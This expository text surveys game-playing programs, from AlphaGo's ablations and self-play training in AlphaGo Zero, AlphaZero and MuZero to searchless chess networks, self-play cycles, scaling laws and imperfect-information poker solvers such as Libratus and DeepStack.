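DeepMind ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. Each had one machine and 5 seconds per move. Versions that searched without the policy network used simple patterns to rate moves.

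| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes (no search) | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

On the same scale, the best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, were rated 1,929 and 1,888. AlphaGo would have beaten both using any two of its value network, policy network and playouts.

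Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating the most, by 813 points. Removing the playouts lowered it by 713 points and removing the value network by only 474, which is more surprising because the value network evaluated positions more accurately than the fast playouts did. The two methods probably make different mistakes, so their average is better than either alone. A playout follows a fight to its end, though with poor moves, while the value network evaluates the whole board at once but can get a fight wrong. These figures apply only to this value network, and the later AlphaGo Zero used no playouts.

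### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when giving it a four-stone handicap, the same handicap professionals then gave the best programs.

In October 2015 a larger version of AlphaGo, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs, played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games they also played, which had shorter time limits. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions during the match than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

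AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a much stronger opponent, 4–1 in March 2016. Commentators called some of its moves beautiful and creative, and DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), singles out move 37 in *From games to biology and beyond*. A program that only imitated people would seldom surprise them, but AlphaGo could choose a move its policy network rated unlikely if the move did well in the search.

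Lee won the fourth game after placing a stone between two of AlphaGo's at move 78. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that the team spent the next day looking for a bug and found none. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou said the bug was simply that Lee had found an ingenious move. The selection rule allows such failures because, if the policy network assigns a reply a very low probability, like move C in the table, the search may barely explore it before the program has to move.

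### Small and large networks in chess

Chess programmers couldn't simply put a network like AlphaGo's into an alpha-beta search. In the best case, a 12-ply search of a chess position needs about 3.7 billion evaluations. At 3 milliseconds each, that would take about four months on one GPU. A chess engine therefore needs either a much faster network or a search that evaluates far fewer positions.

Stockfish, generally considered the strongest engine, uses a network that needs little computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as combining alpha-beta search with NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network that Yu Nasu introduced in 2018. The network's input records which piece is on which square, and its first layer, by far the largest, adds up a set of weights for each piece. Most moves change the square of only one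 piece, so the engine can update the previous total by subtracting the weights for the old square and adding those for the new one. The remaining layers are small enough to calculate from scratch. This suits alpha-beta search, since each position is one move away from the one before it in the tree.

Stockfish 16's neural network also drew on human chess knowledge. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) notes that the network learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, which used rules written by people.

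Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, runs a large network on GPUs and uses Monte Carlo tree search, so it examines far fewer positions than engines such as Stockfish. Its network was originally convolutional, a design that suits chess less well than Go because a bishop or rook can cross the whole board in one move. The newer version is a transformer, which lets each square draw directly on information from every other. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared two Leela networks of nearly equal size. Playing without search, the convolutional network had a rating of 2096 and the transformer 2374. In the full engine, the transformer added over 100 points, while 14 months of work on Stockfish, from version 16 to 17, had added about 46.

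Stockfish and Leela both play chess at the highest level. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the Computer Chess Rating Lists gave Stockfish 3652 points and Leela 3444 on 19 April 2026. With a 208-point lead, Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela. Yet Monroe and colleagues report that Leela, with the new network, beat Stockfish in the final of one cup run by the Top Chess Engine Championship and won two other events with about 40 entrants each. A few tournament wins are weaker evidence than a rating based on many games, but no comparison of the two programs can be exact, because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela needs GPUs.

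### Playing chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a network could judge positions well enough to make search unnecessary, using a transformer with 270 million weights. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The transformer learned to predict these evaluations. To play, it rates each legal move and picks the best, without calculating the opponent's replies.

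The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization cannot explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzles began from positions in the training data. Its input left out the earlier positions of the game, so it could not detect when a move would allow a draw by repetition, and the programmers had to add a workaround.

The network's playing strength is harder to state. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Skepticism about DeepMind's grandmaster-level chess without search*, questioned the claim, but an update accepted it after the researchers described unpublished results. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, still prefer "master", because online ratings run well above tournament ratings and nobody has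 tested such networks in slow games. The only other recorded games against a person that they found are five reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Leela's transformer, playing without search, won all five against someone rated about 2100.

Leela's transformer now plays better without search than Ruoss's network does. In Monroe and colleagues' tournament, it had a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for Ruoss's network, and used about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. Its rating rose to 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move instead of choosing a move directly.

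Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the network further by having it play against itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8. Training the network on puzzles alone raised its puzzle score from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating by about 258 points, so a puzzle score can be a poor guide to playing strength.

They also measured how well Leela's transformer found forced checkmates before any of this extra training. To solve a puzzle, it had to find a correct move at every turn. The last column is each success rate divided by the one in the row above. This is a rough estimate of how often the transformer found the first move, assuming that a longer puzzle becomes a typical shorter one after that move.

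| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | Estimated success on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The longer puzzles are harder because they require more correct moves and because the first move is harder to find. A full-width search of nine plies would find all the five-move mates. In 71% of the puzzles the network failed, it ranked the correct move second, so a search that compared only its highest-ranked moves could correct many of its mistakes.

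### How much search a better network can replace

The table gives ratings for several programs with and without search. The AlphaZero and Leela ratings come from Ruoss and colleagues, who used an older, convolutional Leela network. The ratings for ChessLFM, another chess network, come from a separate test reported in *CHSM8* (2026), so they are comparable only with each other.

| Program | Without search | With search | Gain |
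|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 478 |
| Leela | 2418 | 2858 | 440 |
| ChessLFM | 1687 | 2001 | 314 |

Leela's network without search played almost as well as AlphaZero with 400 steps of tree search per move, so a better network replaced most of the benefit of AlphaZero's search. But when Leela was also allowed to search, it gained nearly as much as AlphaZero had. A better network therefore raises the level from which the search starts, without making the search much less useful. The gain takes time, however, and ChessLFM needed about 30 times as long per move for its extra 314 points.

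The strongest searchless networks can play without search because they were trained on the results of other programs' searches. Ruoss's network learned from Stockfish's searches, and Leela's learned from moves chosen by tree search. Ruoss's network was still 412 points weaker than the Stockfish that supplied its training data.

What a network learns this way may not carry over to unfamiliar positions. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, but they move as usual. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Ruoss's network drops to something closer to amateur level at this game. A full-width search can still find any forced mate within its depth, because it needs only the rules.

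## Why programs could learn these games by playing themselves

AlphaGo's policy network learned from people's games, and the strongest searchless chess networks learned from other programs' searches. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned only by playing against itself, starting from the rules of Go and random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

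### What the rules supply

The supply of human games is limited. The 160,000 games from KGS were so few that AlphaGo's first value network memorised their results. A computer that knows the rules can produce new games as long as it runs, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days. If a game lasts 200 moves, a single copy playing nonstop would have needed about 12 years, but many copies can play at once.

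The rules also determine the correct result of every game, so nobody has to pay an expert to judge it. But the result is for the whole game, not for each move. A player can make a hundred good moves and lose because of one bad one, so the program still has to work out which moves caused the loss.

Finally, self-play gives a program an opponent of exactly its own strength. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* why a much weaker opponent teaches a program almost nothing. If a program improves by 50 Elo points, its expected score against an opponent it used to equal rises from 50% to 57%, which is easy to notice. Against an opponent 800 points weaker, its expected score rises only from 99.0% to 99.3%. A much stronger opponent also teaches it little, because the program loses nearly every game whether or not it has improved. A copy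 of the program gets stronger whenever the program does, so the games stay informative.

### Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon

Arthur Samuel of IBM described the first well-known program of this kind in 1959. It played checkers with a minimax search and an evaluation function that added up features Samuel had chosen, each with its own weight. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played against another, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed. After each move, Alpha compared its evaluation of the position with the score it got by searching ahead, and changed its weights to bring the two closer. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. The program became a better-than-average player.

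Samuel's method trained the program's evaluations to match later evaluations, but didn't tie them to who won. A function that gave every position the same score would match perfectly, but would be useless for choosing moves. Samuel guarded against this by fixing a large weight for being ahead in pieces, so the program relied on a human judgement where it could have used the result of the game, as determined by the rules.

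TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned from the results of its games. Its neural network estimated a player's chance of winning from a given position. If the estimate was 60% before a move and 70% afterward, training raised the first estimate a little. At the end of the game, training moved the last estimate toward the actual result. Over many games, the results influenced the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. After 1.5 million games against itself, TD-Gammon lost a 40-game session to the expert Bill Robertie by a single point. Backgammon's dice helped by leading the program into varied positions, whereas a chess or Go program that always plays the move it rates highest will repeat the same game.

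This approach took longer to work in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, mentions two earlier programs that learned Go by self-play. NeuroGo used a network designed around Go concepts such as eyes and territory, and RLGO gave a weight to every possible 3-by-3 pattern of stones. Both remained weak amateurs, so unlimited games with correctly scored results were evidently not enough to produce strong play.

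### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. For a position, it gives a probability p for each move and a value v from −1 (lost) to +1 (won) for the player to move. Training repeats a cycle:

1. **Search.** In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 trials of Monte Carlo tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and there are no playouts.
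2. **Record the search's preferences.** The share of trials that went to each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does, because the search has looked at what happens next.
3. **Play on.** For the first 30 moves, the program picks moves at random in proportion to π, and after that it plays the most-searched move. It also adds random noise to the network's suggestions at the start of each search, so that any move has some chance of a trial.
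4. **Score the game.** The rules determine the winner, and every position in the game gets a result z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if not.
5. **Train.** The computer draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights so that p moves toward π and v moves toward z.
6. **Test.** After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the self-play games, and the cycle starts again with a better search.

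Training reduces this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. The second is a sum over all moves a, and is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The third discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. Here θ stands for all the network's weights, and c is 0.0001.

In an invented position with three legal moves, the network rates move A highest, but the search uses 1,120 of its 1,600 trials on move B. The player whose turn it is goes on to lose the game.

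| | A | B | C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| Target from the search and the result | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −1 |
| Network after training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

Before training, the value term is (−1 − 0.20)² = 1.44 and the move term is 1.09, so the loss is 2.53 without the small weight penalty. After training, the terms are 1.21 and 0.93, for a loss of 2.14. A real update would change the outputs much less. The next time the program reaches a similar position, its search favors B more from the start and can use the saved trials to look deeper.

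A position can get a target of −1 even if the player lost through a mistake made 50 moves later. But the network learns from many similar positions. If players win 60% of them and lose the rest, the average result is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, which is the value of v that minimises the squared error.

At first the network's evaluations are uninformative, and a search guided by them is hardly better. The first useful information comes from the final scores of nearly random games, which Brügmann had found informative in 1993, and from searches near the end of a game, which can reach a final position and score it exactly. Once the network can evaluate late positions, searches from slightly earlier positions improve, much as in backward induction.

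### What self-play achieved in Go

Silver and colleagues list everything AlphaGo Zero was given in advance: the legal moves, the position each move leads to, the scoring rule, and the fact that the board is a grid that looks the same after a rotation or reflection. It wasn't even given the rule of thumb against filling one's own eyes, which all earlier programs had used. In self-play, it scored every stone left on the board as alive, because human scoring doesn't work if a game stops before the players have settled the borders.

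After three hours of self-play, the program focused on capturing stones, as beginners do. By 19 hours, its moves reflected how groups of stones survive or are captured. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to favor some that they hadn't known. It learned ladders surprisingly late, though beginners learn them in their first lessons.

After 36 hours of training, the program was stronger than the version that beat Lee. In the 100–0 match, it ran on one machine with four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, while its opponent used 48 TPUs. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. The table gives ratings from a tournament with 5 seconds per move.

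| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the network is nearly as strong as the whole system that beat Fan Hui. Search adds 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo formula held for a gap this large, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Search added far fewer points for the chess networks in the previous section, but the settings differed, and frequent draws in chess reduce rating differences.

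AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win was due partly to a better network design as well as to self-play. Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same set of games. Changing the type of network raised the program's rating by over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one raised it by about 600 more.

A fairer test of human data compared two networks of the same design, one trained on the KGS games and the other, AlphaGo Zero's, trained by self-play. The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. Predicting human moves is a different goal from winning, and a network that copies good players also copies their mistakes.

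### AlphaZero and Stockfish

AlphaZero applied nearly the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It no longer used the symmetries of the Go board, which chess lacks, and predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws. It also dropped the 400-game test and always played with its latest network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues give these results in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018):

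| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | Won 61% of games |

The training times are short because 5,000 TPUs played the games. One TPU would have taken about five years to produce those for chess.

AlphaZero searched 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish searched 60 million. AlphaZero still won their match when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and so searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Monte Carlo tree search had done badly at chess when it relied on random playouts or a simple evaluation function, but a learned network made it competitive with the best alpha-beta programs.

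It is less clear how much stronger AlphaZero was than Stockfish. An earlier match, reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), ended with 28 wins for AlphaZero, 72 draws and no losses. A blog post, *Truth From Zero?* (2017), puts this lead at only about 100 Elo points and reports widespread criticism of the match conditions. Stockfish had one minute for every move, easy or hard, no opening book or endgame tablebases, and little memory for its 64 processor threads. The 1,000-game match in the table used a normal tournament time limit. AlphaZero scored 57.5% in that match, a modest lead of about 52 Elo points over an engine whose evaluation people had refined for years. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

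Self-play also works for games that hardly anyone has played. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* describes how researchers changed one rule of chess at a time and trained a new network from scratch for each of nine variants. In one variant, pawns can also move sideways, and AlphaZero used that option for 12% of its moves. It often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is usually a bad trade in ordinary chess but reasonable when pawns are more mobile. The variants had no experts who could judge its play, so the researchers assumed that the same training would produce play about as good as in ordinary chess.

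### Why a program need not know how people play

In a two-player zero-sum game, a program that learned a perfect strategy only by playing itself would not struggle against people, even though they play differently.

If a program plays each colour equally often and uses a strategy that even the best possible opponent can't beat on average, it scores at least 50% against everyone, including players whose style it has never encountered. Their mistakes can only help it, because their loss is its gain. When both players use such strategies, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but a player is equally safe using a strategy from any of them.

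Self-play can fall short when a task requires cooperation. Two copies of a driving program could learn to keep left, which is also a Nash equilibrium because neither would gain by switching to the right alone. But a copy that keeps left in France will crash. To drive there, the program needs the local convention, which it can't learn from self-play. A chess program doesn't need to match its opponents' conventions because it doesn't depend on their cooperation.

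Because the players' interests are opposed, self-play also can't settle on the wrong answer if the learner finds an improvement whenever one exists. Training continues as long as some strategy beats the current version, so it can stop only at a version that is unbeatable.

Self-play can still fail in two ways. A real learner can miss an improvement and may then stop at a strategy that loses to one it never tried, or its training may never settle on a strategy.

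### When self-play goes round in circles

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game in which training never settles. If the program starts by always playing rock, it learns to beat itself with paper, then paper with scissors, and then scissors with rock. Each version beats the one before it every time, yet the fourth is identical to the first. Balduzzi and colleagues trace the problem to self-play's assumption that a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. Elo ratings depend on much the same assumption, so they are meaningless for the rock, paper and scissors versions.

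*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that self-play provably reaches a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, but can cycle through strategies in games such as poker. Backward induction helps to explain the difference. In chess, the best last move doesn't depend on the opponent's habits, so a learner that tries every move often enough will find it. It can then find the best second-to-last move, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors, the best choice depends on the opponent's choice, and the only safe strategy is to choose at random with equal chances.

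The backward argument works for a program that stores each position separately and keeps returning to all of them. No program can do this for chess or Go. AlphaZero uses a neural network, in which a change that improves the estimate for one position can worsen the estimate for another, so the argument's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Cycles also exist in games with perfect information. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats the next, with the last beating the first. The proof gives every strategy a number. The players begin by placing stones only in their own half of the board, and the order in which they fill the points encodes their numbers. Each player then looks up the pair of numbers in a table, and the one listed as the loser resigns. The table can contain any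 pattern of wins, including a cycle of this length.

Nobody would play such strategies, so cycles matter only if they occur among good ones. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that many games are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling. Players at the bottom lose to everyone, many styles in the middle beat one another in circles, and the cycles shrink near the top. For chess and Go, the lack of cycles at the very tip follows from the proof that every position has a value. A perfect player who plays both colours loses to nobody, so they can't be part of a cycle. The proof doesn't establish how quickly the top narrows below that point.

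To measure this, they created about 1,000 players for each of several games by varying the depth or amount of search, and played them against each other. Cycling was greatest among players of middling skill and decreased among weaker and stronger ones. Their Go board was only 3 by 3, however. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same pattern among people in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, using records of over a billion online games. Cycles were most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and became rarer among stronger players. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

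Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training. At each step, they replaced the oldest member of a group with the weakest new player that could beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through the same strategies, while groups above a certain size nearly always reached the best ones, because they included enough styles that a new member could not succeed just by countering one of them.

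AlphaZero improved even though it trained only against its latest self. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search lifted it from the start above the skill levels where cycles among strategies are most common. That is plausible, but they infer it partly from the success of such simple training, so AlphaZero's success is not independent evidence for the explanation. The training records do show that cycling wasn't a practical problem. AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly, without the swings that earlier research had suggested, and AlphaZero performed similarly in every repeated run.

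### Trading training for search

AlphaZero was too expensive to train hundreds of times, so Jones (2021) studied a smaller version in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using the game Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes, saved 2,800 versions during training and had them play about 700 million games. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

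Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points on every board size. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a lottery where one player draws two random numbers, the other draws one, and the highest number wins. It is unknown whether this is a coincidence.

Training and search could replace each other. With ten times as much training, a network needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, so a search of 64 positions could shrink to about four. Training takes more computation at first, but it improves play in every later game, while a search helps with only one move. The gains from extra search also level off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to Jones's data that accurately predicted the results of larger searches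 from those of smaller ones.

Perfect play was much harder to reach than improvement. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Reaching it on a 9-by-9 board took just under three hours on one graphics processor. If the pattern continued, 11 by 11 would take six days and 19 by 19 nearly 100,000 years. Self-play therefore doesn't avoid the growth in computation that makes large games hard to solve.

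*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises later experiments by Neumann and Gros with Connect Four and Pentago, in which strength also grew predictably with both computation and network size. For any given amount of training computation there was a best network size, since a larger network leaves time for fewer games. All these games are small and have simple rules, so the exact rates may not apply to chess or Go.

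### Whether the program needs the rules

AlphaZero uses the rules both to play its training games and to look ahead during a search. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, does not use them in its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

MuZero uses one network to turn the board into a list of numbers. A second network takes those numbers and a possible move and produces a new list, which stands for the position after the move. A third estimates the value and the best moves from either list. The search applies the second network repeatedly, so it can look many moves ahead without working out where the pieces would be. Training compares MuZero's predictions with what happened over five moves of a real game. The lists only need to contain whatever helps predict the moves, the value and the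 result, so they don't have to describe the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go. In Go, its search performed as well as that of a program using the real rules, even at 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as the searches it had trained on. It also set a record average score on 57 Atari video games, again without being given the rules.

MuZero had to learn how chess works, but it still learned from real games. A conventional program ran them and supplied the legal moves in the actual position and the final result. People had to provide this fast, exact version of chess, in which MuZero could make a million mistakes using only electricity.

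A learned model may also be less reliable than the rules when play is unfamiliar. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The model's predictions got worse the more a sequence of actions differed from those MuZero had trained on. MuZero coped because its policy network steered the search toward familiar actions. The paper did not test board games, where MuZero's search compared well with search using the real rules. But the difference could matter for a strange but brilliant move, because the rules of chess give the correct position after any legal move, however unusual.

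## What changes with hidden information, chance or more players

Chess and Go have every property in the definition, so studying them alone can't show which properties mattered. Other games lack at least one. Poker and Stratego hide information, backgammon has dice, and Diplomacy has seven players. Programs now play all of these games very well, but for some of them programmers had to give up methods that had worked for chess.

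### A coin that only one player can see

When players can't see everything, a position no longer has a value of its own. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) demonstrates this with a game called Coin Toss. Only player 1 sees how a fair coin lands. Player 1 can then sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it is heads and losing 50 cents if it is tails, or make player 2 guess how it landed. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and gains a dollar if it is wrong. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains.

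Suppose player 2 guesses heads with probability q. If player 1 keeps a coin that landed heads, player 2 is wrong with probability 1 − q and right with probability q, so player 1 earns 1 − 2q on average. If the coin landed tails, player 1 earns 2q − 1 on average by keeping it. Player 1 compares these amounts with the sale prices and takes the better option each time.

| q | Player 1's best option with heads | Player 1's best option with tails | Player 1's average |
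|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep, +1.00 | Sell, −0.50 | +0.25 |
| 1/4 | Either, +0.50 | Either, −0.50 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Sell, +0.50 | Keep, 0 | +0.25 |
| 1 | Sell, +0.50 | Keep, +1.00 | +0.75 |

The last column always equals the distance between q and 1/4, so player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time. Player 2 can't do better than tie on average, because player 1 can always average 0 by selling every coin.

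If the sale prices are swapped, so that tails earns 50 cents and heads costs 50 cents, the same calculation shows that player 2 should guess heads three-quarters of the time. Someone who kept to the old strategy would lose 50 cents a game. Yet player 2 has the same information, the same two guesses and the same payoffs as before. Only the sale prices have changed, and player 2 guesses only when player 1 hasn't sold. The prices still matter because player 1 is keener to keep whichever coin sells badly, and player 2 has to discourage that by guessing it more often.

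In chess, by contrast, a player who is a rook ahead doesn't need to know what would have happened after a different opening.

Ordinary search also fails for a related reason: how good a move is in these games depends on how often the player makes it. If player 1 keeps heads and tails equally often, both guesses have an average value of 0. A program that simply picks the highest value could then guess heads every time, and player 1 could exploit that for 75 cents a game. Brown and Sandholm point out the same problem in rock-paper-scissors in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Rock is as good as any other choice against an opponent who chooses at random, but an opponent can beat a program that always plays rock by switching to paper. Bluffing in poker also works only if players don't do it all the time.

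### How poker programs coped

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and five public cards appear in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each stage. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. The two-player version without a limit on bets has about 10^161 decision points, compared with the roughly 10^170 usually given for Go.

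For a long time programmers dealt with poker's hidden cards by computing a strategy for the entire game in advance. They usually used counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays against itself and keeps a running total of "regret" for each move. Regret is how much more the move would have earned than the program's actual strategy did. The program then chooses moves in proportion to their positive regret.

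Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. A program starts by choosing all three moves equally often, and its opponent plays paper. Rock would have scored −1, paper 0 and scissors +1, while the program's mixture scored 0 on average, so these numbers are also the regrets. Next time it plays scissors. If the opponent now plays rock, the program scores −1, and the total regrets become 0 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors. Its next mixture is two-thirds paper and one-third scissors. The mixture keeps changing, but if both players learn this way, each player's average mixture over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. This holds for any two-player zero-sum game, including poker, where the program keeps separate totals for each situation it can recognise.

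This method essentially solved two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes in 2015. The no-limit game was too large, so programmers solved a simplified version that treated a $101 bet like a $100 bet and grouped similar hands. The resulting programs were weak. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that one of them, Claudico, lost to professionals in 2015 by 9 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets at the start of a hand, and professionals consider 5 per 100 hands a sizable margin.) An automatic search for weaknesses could beat four other programs by over 300 big blinds per 100 hands, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

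Chess programs avoid crude simplifications of the game by concentrating on the current position. Brown and Sandholm (2017) did something similar in their poker program, Libratus. It first solves a simplified game to get a "blueprint" strategy for the whole of poker. Late in a hand, it solves the rest of that hand again in much more detail.

A program could do this by assuming that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, but the opponent could exploit that assumption. If the blueprint in Coin Toss has player 1 keep three-quarters of heads and half of tails, a coin that player 2 has to guess is heads 60% of the time. A program that trusted this figure would always guess heads, and player 1 could then sell every heads and keep every tails.

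Libratus guards against this by adding an option to the part of the game it is solving. With each possible hand, the imaginary opponent can either play on or take a fixed payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value. If a new strategy let some hands win more than their payments, the opponent would play on with those hands and take the payment with the others. The payments come from a solution of the whole game, so they reflect branches that the players didn't enter, such as selling the coin in Coin Toss. Brown and Sandholm proved that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, a perfect opponent can gain at most 2Δ more than against the best possible strategy for that part of the game.

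In tests on small versions of poker, the safe method always made the strategy at least four times harder to exploit. Trusting the blueprint worked even better in one game, but in another it made the strategy nearly ten times easier to exploit than not re-solving at all.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in two-player hold'em and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Each night it worked out replies to bet sizes that its opponents had used often but that its precomputed blueprint strategy did not cover.

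DeepStack, which researchers in Alberta and Prague developed at about the same time, was closer to a chess program because it stopped its search early and used an evaluation function. AlphaGo's value network takes a board and returns one number, while DeepStack's network takes the public cards, the pot size and each player's range, which is the probability that the player holds each possible hand. It returns a value for every hand that either player might have. The researchers trained it on about 11 million random situations that they had solved by computer. Looking only four actions ahead reduced the problem from 10^160 decision points to 10^17, and considering only a few bet sizes reduced it to about 10^7, which one graphics card could solve in under five seconds.

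Libratus's match was a harder test than DeepStack's. DeepStack beat 33 professionals by 49 big blinds per 100 hands over 44,852 hands, but Brown and Sandholm object that these players weren't specialists in the two-player game and that DeepStack was never shown to beat earlier programs.

Training a network like DeepStack's takes a lot of computation. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos proposed letting the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the game where the search stops. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, including an opponent who always plays paper would reveal the problem with always playing rock. The six-player poker program Pluribus used this idea in 2019. According to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, each simulated player could continue with the blueprint or with a version of it biased toward folding, calling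 or raising. Pluribus needed only two ordinary processors during play.

These methods still depend on the blueprint, and Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) warn in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that a poor blueprint may lead to a poor refined strategy. They also show that Libratus-style problems can have many solutions that look equally good but differ in the full game. In their tests, choosing among these solutions more carefully sometimes made a strategy twice as hard to exploit, or more.

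### Too many possibilities to list

A hold'em hand is one of only 1,326 pairs of cards, so a poker program can calculate a value for each. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 ways. Storing one byte for each arrangement would take more than 10^21 one-terabyte drives.

Fog of War chess comes close to a controlled experiment on hidden information, since it is chess with perfect information removed. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. There are often a million positions that a player can't rule out, and sometimes a billion. Reasoning about what the opponent might think, and what the opponent might think the player thinks, can involve 10^18 positions.

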